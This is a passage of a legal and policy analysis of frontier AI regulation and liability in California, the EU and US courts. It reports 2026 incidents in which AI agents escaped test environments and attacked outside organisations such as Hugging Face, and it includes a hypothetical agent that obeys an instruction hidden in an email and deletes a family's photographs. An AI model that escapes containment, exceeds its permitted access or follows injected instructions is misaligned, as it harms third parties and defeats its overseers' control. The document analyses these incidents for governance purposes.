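California could also combine the two approaches by setting a short baseline and requiring companies to write and follow their own frameworks for everything else. The baseline might cover the measures that are hardest to justify omitting, such as isolating dangerous models during tests and reporting every escape. European pollution law works roughly like this, since the permit range sets a limit but lets the operator choose the technique.

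### Whether Washington will override the states

Congress could pre-empt, or override, all of these laws by passing a federal one. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law.

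In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state laws. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* described strong support for an override among congressional Republicans and AI lobbyists. The administration became more worried about dangerous models that spring, but testing them before release was voluntary under its June order. Congress had not enacted a general override by mid-November, when Newsom urged it to adopt California's proposals or at least treat them as a minimum.

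The effect of a federal law on these state laws would depend largely on whether it set a minimum or a maximum. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days as a minimum, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline and Illinois could still require outside evaluations. If Congress made 15 days the only permitted deadline, New York could no longer enforce its shorter one. If Congress barred states from regulating frontier models without replacing their laws, a company that broke its framework would no longer face a penalty under SB 53, though it might still face a lawsuit under older laws if Congress left those in place.

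## The European Union's code of practice for AI models, 2025 to 2026

California penalises developers for breaking frameworks they wrote themselves. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead imposes general duties on every developer that offers highly capable models in the EU. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, which apply whether or not a developer follows the code.

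### Four open-ended duties

Article 55 of the Act sets out the main safety duties. They cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, that are advanced enough to pose a "systemic risk" of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

*Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to test their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including by attacking the models. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and give the model and its hardware "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could fine anyone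 for breaking them.

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or which attackers a company must be able to keep out. The Act left those details to codes of practice, and the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the first one. The experts in charge of the safety chapter finished in about nine months, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025.

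### From company practice to detailed measures

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) takes its structure from the companies' safety frameworks. A company that signs the chapter must write such a framework, give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it, and review it at least once a year. The company must also give each revision a date, a version number and an explanation.

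The code also requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Some companies' voluntary frameworks leave out loss of control or manipulation.

The companies' capability thresholds become "risk tiers", which must be measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A signatory may keep developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a margin for error. When it releases the model, it generally has to send the AI Office a report that justifies this conclusion and describes what would make the conclusion wrong. Independent outside evaluators must usually test the model as well, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

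The code replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The code lists specific security measures for protecting model weights, such as encryption and multi-factor authentication. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Britain's approved safety codes work in a similar way. This approach gives companies more freedom to devise their own measures than the American toy standard does.

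The code is weakest on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, because each company sets its own criteria. Stelling and colleagues had found that the voluntary frameworks did little to define acceptable risk. The code requires companies to write a definition and show it to a regulator, but it doesn't set a maximum risk.

### Keeping up with the state of the art

The noise limit in Britain's 1972 code stayed at 90 decibels while scientists learned more about hearing loss. To avoid becoming outdated in the same way, the AI code requires some work, such as model evaluations, to be at least state of the art. It defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond the best practice that developers already accept.

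Suppose a company tests whether its models sabotage their users' work, and its method catches 60 per cent of planted cases. Two years later a university publishes a method that catches 90 per cent at a similar cost. If the company keeps using the old method, it will probably no longer be doing enough to comply with the code, even though it is testing the same way as when it signed.

Factory operators learn that the best techniques have changed when the Commission publishes new emission ranges. Nobody publishes an equivalent for AI evaluations, so each company must judge when the state of the art has changed. The AI Office may disagree with that judgment, possibly after an accident. A forum of signatories chaired by the AI Office could reduce this uncertainty if it published what its members agreed on.

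### What following the code is worth

The European Parliament's research service calls the code non-binding (EPRS, 2025), but the Act gives it some legal weight and treats companies differently depending on which document they follow.

| What the company follows | Legal position under Article 55 |
|---|---|
| The code of practice | It may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, until a harmonised standard is published |
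| A harmonised standard | It gets a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers |
| Neither | It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess |

Article 53, which covers documentation and copyright for general-purpose models of all sizes, has the same three options. All three remain in the version of the law dated 27 July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*.

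The code therefore gives a company less protection than a harmonised standard would. In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate for demonstrating compliance. That makes it hard for the Commission to argue later that the code's measures were too weak. But the Commission can still find that a company didn't carry them out, and because the code creates no presumption of compliance, it doesn't have to accept the company's evidence.

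Signing alone proves little, since the benefit comes from following the code. The Commission can fine a company for violating the Act, but not for breaking the code in itself. Violations of the Act include giving the Commission misleading answers or refusing it access to a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

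Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. The article doesn't state whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines for model developers treat them as a possible reason for leniency. A company that followed the code carefully but missed one reporting deadline by a day would have a much stronger claim to leniency than one that signed the code and then ignored it.

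### General validity and later standards

The Act as adopted in 2024 allowed the Commission to go further and approve a code by implementing act, which would give the code "general validity" throughout the EU. National governments would first vote on the text in a committee, much as they do on the pollution limits. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117*, the Commission could have written common rules itself if no adequate code had been ready in time.

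It is unclear how much difference general validity would make. The phrase suggests a code that applies to everyone, but Article 55 lets companies that do not follow "an approved code of practice" show that they comply in another way. Under that wording, even a formally approved code would remain optional. The 2025 finding of adequacy was not a formal approval, and the Commission still describes the code as voluntary.

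A harmonised standard, which does not yet exist for these models, would be a larger change. The Court of Justice treats such standards as part of EU law, and companies that met one would no longer depend on the Commission's view of the code. Once a standard was published, companies could no longer rely on the code under Article 55, though they could still argue that the code's measures were an adequate alternative.

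The standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, are also late. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, but they missed that date, and the EU has since postponed the rules the standards were meant to support. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU did not postpone the duties in Article 55, probably because the code was already available.

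### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed despite concerns that the code could slow the use of AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. Many of the smaller signatories don't make models advanced enough for the safety chapter to matter.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

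Meta refused to sign at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second objection has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention five-day deadlines or outside evaluators. But a document meant to explain "adequate" has to add detail. Meta's stronger argument is that a company can meet its duties without following every measure in the code, and the Act allows it to try.

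DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either, but the Act's duties apply to them if they offer sufficiently advanced models in the EU.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to fine model developers began on 2 August 2026. A regulation on how it evaluates models and conducts cases followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information.

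Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

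The AI Office later turned to the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. On 9 October the European Commission convened its scientific advisers for a special meeting on loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic had both provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the AI Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk, 2026).

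Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not yet fined any developer under Article 55.

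### Does the Act cover tests?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence, because both incidents happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have argued that the Commission therefore has no power to act on the escapes.

The other side can point to Article 55, which requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development". That word would mean little if the law covered nothing that happens before release. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The agents did reach real computers, but the companies had not intended to test them there, so whether this exception applies is debatable. If a model was already on sale in the EU, the exemption for testing before release would not apply.

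The code is clearer, because signatories promise to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. But a promise in a voluntary code cannot extend the Commission's power to fine. If a court decided that the Act does not cover these tests, the companies might have broken the code without breaking the law. The code would still be useful evidence of which precautions they considered necessary.

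### Is the code really optional?

The first argument that the code is binding in practice is that refusing it is burdensome. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company outside the code compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The company would then have to study the whole code anyway, and justify each departure to officials who know the code much better than they know the company's alternative.

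Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, similarly writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This differs slightly from the Act, which requires companies that haven't signed to comply with the Act's own duties another way. If officials use the code's chapters as their checklist, they may reject an unusual but effective safety method because it doesn't match any item.

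On the other hand, Meta has gone more than a year without signing the code or being fined, and xAI accepted one chapter and rejected two. Signatories also keep a great deal of freedom, because they choose their own risk criteria and the AI Office mostly sees what they send it. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to check these itself.

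The code is now between the second and third steps on the scale of hardness for a company that departs from it. The company has to explain its alternative and show that it is adequate, but the Act doesn't presume that the company is in breach. To fine the company, the Commission would normally have to prove a violation, and the EU's courts could review the decision. The code is still legally optional, but a small developer without a large compliance department may find signing much cheaper than refusing.

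### Claims for damages

Fines do not compensate victims, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue companies for carelessness with AI. The EU's new Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market after that date and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product.

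The directive imposes strict liability, so the injured person has to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link. A court must presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A safety rule used this way is at the third step on the scale.

Suppose an AI agent on a home computer follows a malicious instruction hidden in an email and deletes a family's photographs, and that the family shows the developer skipped the adversarial testing required by Article 55. The developer would probably answer that Article 55 aims to prevent large-scale harm, and that it regulates models rather than finished products. A court could accept either argument, and then the presumption would not apply.

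Breaking the code would not by itself trigger the presumption, because the code is not mandatory. The family could still use the code to show what Article 55 requires, or what level of safety the public is entitled to expect. The code could also weaken a common defence. A manufacturer usually escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That is difficult to prove if a test recommended under the code would have found the defect.

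The directive may help victims most by giving them access to evidence. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, such as its internal test results. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective.

Hugging Face could not have used any of this against OpenAI, even if the directive had already applied. Only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes property and data used for professional purposes. A company attacked by another company's AI agents has to rely on other law, such as negligence.

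## Lawsuits against AI developers and the meaning of reasonable care, 2024 to 2026

A company in Hugging Face's position could sue for negligence in an American court without waiting for a law about AI. If judges and juries used the frontier safety frameworks to decide what counts as reasonable care, the frameworks could become binding in practice without legislation.

### The argument from the companies' own words

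*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) makes the fullest case that AI companies' safety frameworks could be used to judge whether they took reasonable care. A developer owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who are not its customers. A company will find it hard to call a harm unforeseeable if it predicted that harm itself, and many developers have publicly acknowledged that criminals could misuse their models. The frameworks also list precautions, so a plaintiff can look for one that the company did not take. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of carelessness.

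In one of the article's hypothetical examples, a model writes a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes through a weakness in the test environment and damages millions of machines. Two years after the article was published, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. After that, a developer could hardly argue in court that nobody had expected such an escape.

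Foreseeability matters most when someone uses the model to commit a crime. The crime can relieve a careless company of liability, but modern courts mostly ask whether the company could have foreseen it. The answer may vary by state. Some courts have rejected claims against gun makers even when the misuse was foreseeable, partly because they thought liability would harm society, and they could treat AI developers the same way.

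*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law. It relies on the tugboat case, in which Hand refused to let common practice settle what was reasonable. But that case left the final decision to judges, who can find a framework too weak, or stricter than reasonable care requires, just as they can find a whole trade's practice inadequate. The paper also uses the phrase "potential legal weight", which describes the position better.

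### Have courts done this yet?

Fryc's claim that courts already use NIST's AI framework to define reasonable care rests on two decisions older than the framework. One, from 2000, concerned a child who fell on a school playground in South Carolina. The school district had never adopted the national guidelines on playground safety, but the court held that the jury should have heard about them. In the other, a 2012 case against a cruise line, a federal court wrote that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive," are admissible.

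Fryc also cites one AI case, about a chatbot, but only to show that plaintiffs are suing over AI as a defective product. The claim about NIST's framework is therefore a prediction, though a sensible one, since a document about AI risk should be no harder to admit as evidence than one about playgrounds.

Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to keep treating AI standards as evidence for some time. Engineers have usually written standards after years of accidents taught them what worked, and courts have used those standards only later. Companies and governments wrote AI standards before there was much settled practice or accident history to draw on. Judges are more comfortable with standards that reflect tested engineering, so Hurwitz and Lu doubt that judges will let the early AI standards define what the law requires.

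The documents may still influence a trial through expert witnesses. Jurors cannot easily judge whether a company trained a model carefully, so an expert needs a recognised point of comparison. The other side's expert may prefer a different document, or argue that the first was written for companies that build models rather than those that use them. Hurwitz and Lu also see some risk that jurors with nothing else to compare against will accept a well-known framework as good enough.

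The forecast is most convincing for capability thresholds, which companies set largely by judgement, and less so for simpler precautions, such as isolating a test environment and monitoring it. Computer security experts have long experience with both, and the escapes of 2026 have added a record of accidents. A court could fairly soon treat these precautions as the minimum for reasonable care.

### A skipped test

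Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model can break into industrial control systems, and to hold back any dangerous model until it has extra safeguards. A rival's framework requires the same test. The developer skips the test for one model to launch it two weeks earlier. A criminal then uses that model to shut down the freezers at a food warehouse, and $6 million of food spoils.

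The warehouse owner was never a customer, but the developer owed reasonable care to people foreseeably at risk, and its own framework describes this kind of attack. The developer is most likely to avoid a duty if the judge thinks companies should not be liable for their customers' crimes.

To prove carelessness, the owner would offer both frameworks as evidence of what a careful developer does. Two documents are weak evidence of a custom, especially if the rival also skips the test in practice, but they do show that developers knew of the danger and thought the test was practical. The jury would still have to weigh the costs. Suppose the test and the delay would have cost $2 million, and the test would have cut the chance of a $100 million attack from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. The test would then have prevented $3 million of expected loss, more than the $2 million cost, so skipping it was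 careless. If another test had already covered most of the same risks, the benefit would be smaller and the developer might win, even though it broke its framework.

The owner must also prove that the attack would probably not have happened if the developer had run the test. Suppose the test had an 80 per cent chance of revealing the danger. If it did, there was a 75 per cent chance that the developer would have added safeguards before release, and an 80 per cent chance that those would have stopped this criminal. The combined chance is

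0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.48,

which is just too low, because a civil claim needs more than 50 per cent. Here the framework can decide the case. The developer promised to hold back a dangerous model, so it can hardly argue that it might have released one anyway. If the jury treats that step as certain, the chance rises to 64 per cent and the owner wins. But if there is also a one in four chance that the criminal would have used another company's model instead, it falls back to 48 per cent. Jurors don't usually multiply percentages, but the developer's lawyers will challenge every one of these steps.

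The spoiled food is ordinary property damage. Restaurants that lost business because the warehouse could not deliver would have more trouble recovering damages, since negligence law often does not cover purely financial losses.

### The same test as a broken promise

The owner could instead argue that the developer broke a promise. The breach would then be easier to prove, because the developer promised a test in its framework and nobody ran it, regardless of what the test would have cost.

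It is hard to show that the developer made the promise to the owner, who had no contract with the developer and had probably never read the framework. Neither of the usual grounds for treating a company's policy as a legal duty applies, because the owner did not rely on the promise and skipping the test made the model no more dangerous than it would have been without the promise.

A hospital that asked about the developer's testing before buying access to the model is in a better position, because it can argue that the framework misled it and that it would otherwise have chosen the rival. It then has to prove only how it would have acted, not what the test would have found. However, it may recover little more than the price it paid unless the model also harmed it.

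Customers have brought a similar claim against Tesla over the name "Full Self-Driving". Hurwitz and Lu describe how the parties argued over what the name meant, partly by citing a technical standard that ranks cars by level of automation. The standard helped show what buyers could reasonably expect, although the customers did not have to prove that Tesla was careless. If an AI company advertises that it follows a published framework, its customers could use the framework in the same way.

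### Suits over harm from chatbots

The first prominent AI injury suits have been about chatbot conversations, a danger that the frontier frameworks hardly cover. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had used its companion chatbot heavily, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had failed to design proper protection for minors. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let the main claims continue.

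The parties reportedly settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided how much care the company owed. Hurwitz and Lu expect more early settlements like this, which would give judges few chances to rule on AI standards but might still make companies change their products. In November 2025, before the settlement, Character Technologies stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

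Hurwitz and Lu also explain that a general risk management programme may be a weak defence in such a case, because a company can have excellent procedures and still have no plan for a teenager who starts talking about self-harm.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, relies more on a company's own rules. Matthew and Maria Raine's 16-year-old son Adam had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months before he took his own life. His parents allege that OpenAI compressed the model's safety testing into one week to launch before a Google product. That October they added a claim that OpenAI had weakened its written instructions for the model. They say an earlier version required it to refuse to discuss self-harm, while a later one required it to stay in the conversation.

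The older version helps the parents because it suggests that a stricter rule was possible, and the change suggests that the company knew what it was giving up. The evidence here came from relaxing a strict internal rule, though lawyers often worry that having such rules creates evidence against a company. Developers that weaken their safety frameworks take a similar risk. There may still be a good reason for the change, since an abrupt refusal could leave a person in distress with nobody to talk to.

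OpenAI also relied on its own documents when it denied responsibility in November 2025. Its terms of use required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards. The company added that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

Boone reported that by November 2026 at least eight state governments had also sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia, suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

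Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for much more. He had sued OpenAI in June, and on 28 September he requested a temporary order to stop it from developing new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). The judge had not ruled by mid-November. But Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Reuters it had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's request and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed to the pause, although OpenAI was also dealing with its agents' escapes.

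### The suit to stop more capable models

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law rather than for negligence. That law lets a plaintiff "borrow" a violation of some other law and ask a judge to stop it. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages this way, but they don't have to wait for a particular accident and trace it to a particular mistake.

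According to Bot Mutiny, the groups call five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Much of the advocacy groups' argument relies on public nuisance, an old body of law about conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property, including computers.

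The groups must also show that they themselves lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which strengthens this part of their case.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with recent incidents and then quotes the companies' leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2015, perhaps partly as a joke, that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Anthropic also warned investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. That warning is probably the most useful of the three in court, because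 a company must word its statements carefully when selling shares.

These statements are good evidence that the companies foresaw a danger, but much weaker evidence of what they should have done about it, since none identifies an available precaution that the companies failed to take. A safety framework would be better evidence than an interview of the precautions a company should have taken. However, the groups claim that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm and no reliable way to control their systems. If so, a company could follow its framework perfectly and still be acting unlawfully. On this theory, the frameworks are more useful to the defence, as evidence that a plan exists.

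A plaintiff with a narrower aim could try to borrow California's SB 53 instead and argue that a developer acted unlawfully by breaking its own framework. The developer would answer that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general.

The nonprofits want the judge to bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day they sued, according to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026). They also want to stop AI from doing research on its own to create more capable AI. Hetzscholdt finds their evidence of safety problems persuasive but doubts that it justifies such an order, since people use aircraft and medicines that nobody can predict perfectly when there are ways to keep the risks acceptable.

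The order would also be hard to apply. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking, and the judge would have to decide whether that made it more capable. In the LabMD case, an appeals court refused to enforce an order that left the company guessing what would satisfy it. An order to isolate dangerous tests would be easier to write and to defend on appeal, but it would give the groups much less than they want. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and none of the companies had filed a response by the following day.

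### California's case against OpenAI

Four days later, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the same laws, but he relied much more on the company's own promises. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely, and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

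OpenAI's public assurances support a claim of deception, which the state can prove without finding a customer who relied on them. The alleged breach of internal policies helps to show that OpenAI knew which precautions it needed and could have taken them. Of these suits, this one comes closest to holding a developer to its own safety rules. Bonta wants court-ordered changes, civil penalties, and the profits from what he calls risky practices.

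OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the state appeared to be singling out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical reports OpenAI had published since the attack. A shared failing is not a defence to negligence, as a court held in a 1932 case about tugs, and it should not excuse a misleading assurance either. But Pusateri's point has some force if no lab knows how to make a model reliably follow instructions, because a court can't easily blame a company for omitting a precaution that nobody has invented. His point is weaker on monitoring, because OpenAI learned of an attack by its own agents only when the victim told it.

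### Protection for companies that comply

Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they accept outside checks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. If a developer chose to join and met a "heightened standard of care", people harmed by a user's misuse of its model could not sue it in tort. Ball expects competing certifiers to try different methods and adapt faster than a single regulator. The proposal includes safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

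Hugging Face could still sue under this scheme, because no customer misused OpenAI's model. The warehouse owner might not be able to, because the attacker was a user. Unless the law took protection away from a developer that broke its promises, a certificate could defeat the owner's claim even if the skipped test would have prevented the attack.

The bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect developers who follow industry best practice also require disclosure. A developer would have to give the state's attorney general a data sheet describing its training data, the risks it foresaw and the results of deliberate attacks on the model, according to Fryc. This disclosure is valuable, but a handful of companies largely decide what counts as best practice, so they could influence the terms of their own protection.

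Kierans and colleagues suggest borrowing from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what American nuclear operators can owe after an accident. They would use limits on liability to encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous safety practices and have a federal body certify them. They acknowledge that a cap does not reduce the harm an accident causes. If Anthropic's warning about insurance is right, a cap set at the amount of insurance available could leave many victims of an AI catastrophe unpaid. Victims could also go unpaid without a cap, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Lawsuits therefore give developers the least incentive to prevent the largest disasters, which are the main subject of the frontier frameworks.

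The main objection to a shield, as van der Merwe and colleagues put it, is that it removes much of companies' reason to do more than it requires. Safety practices could then stop improving while researchers still know little about which ones work. The British noise code had this effect on a smaller scale.

A shield might also encourage companies to investigate and record the dangers of their models, which they may otherwise avoid doing because a plaintiff could later use the records against them. But legislatures could deal with that problem without taking away the right to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate, or making a proper investigation count as evidence of care. A developer that ran the promised test, recorded the result and acted on it would then have a better defence than one that skipped it, and the warehouse owner could still argue that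 its safeguards were too weak.
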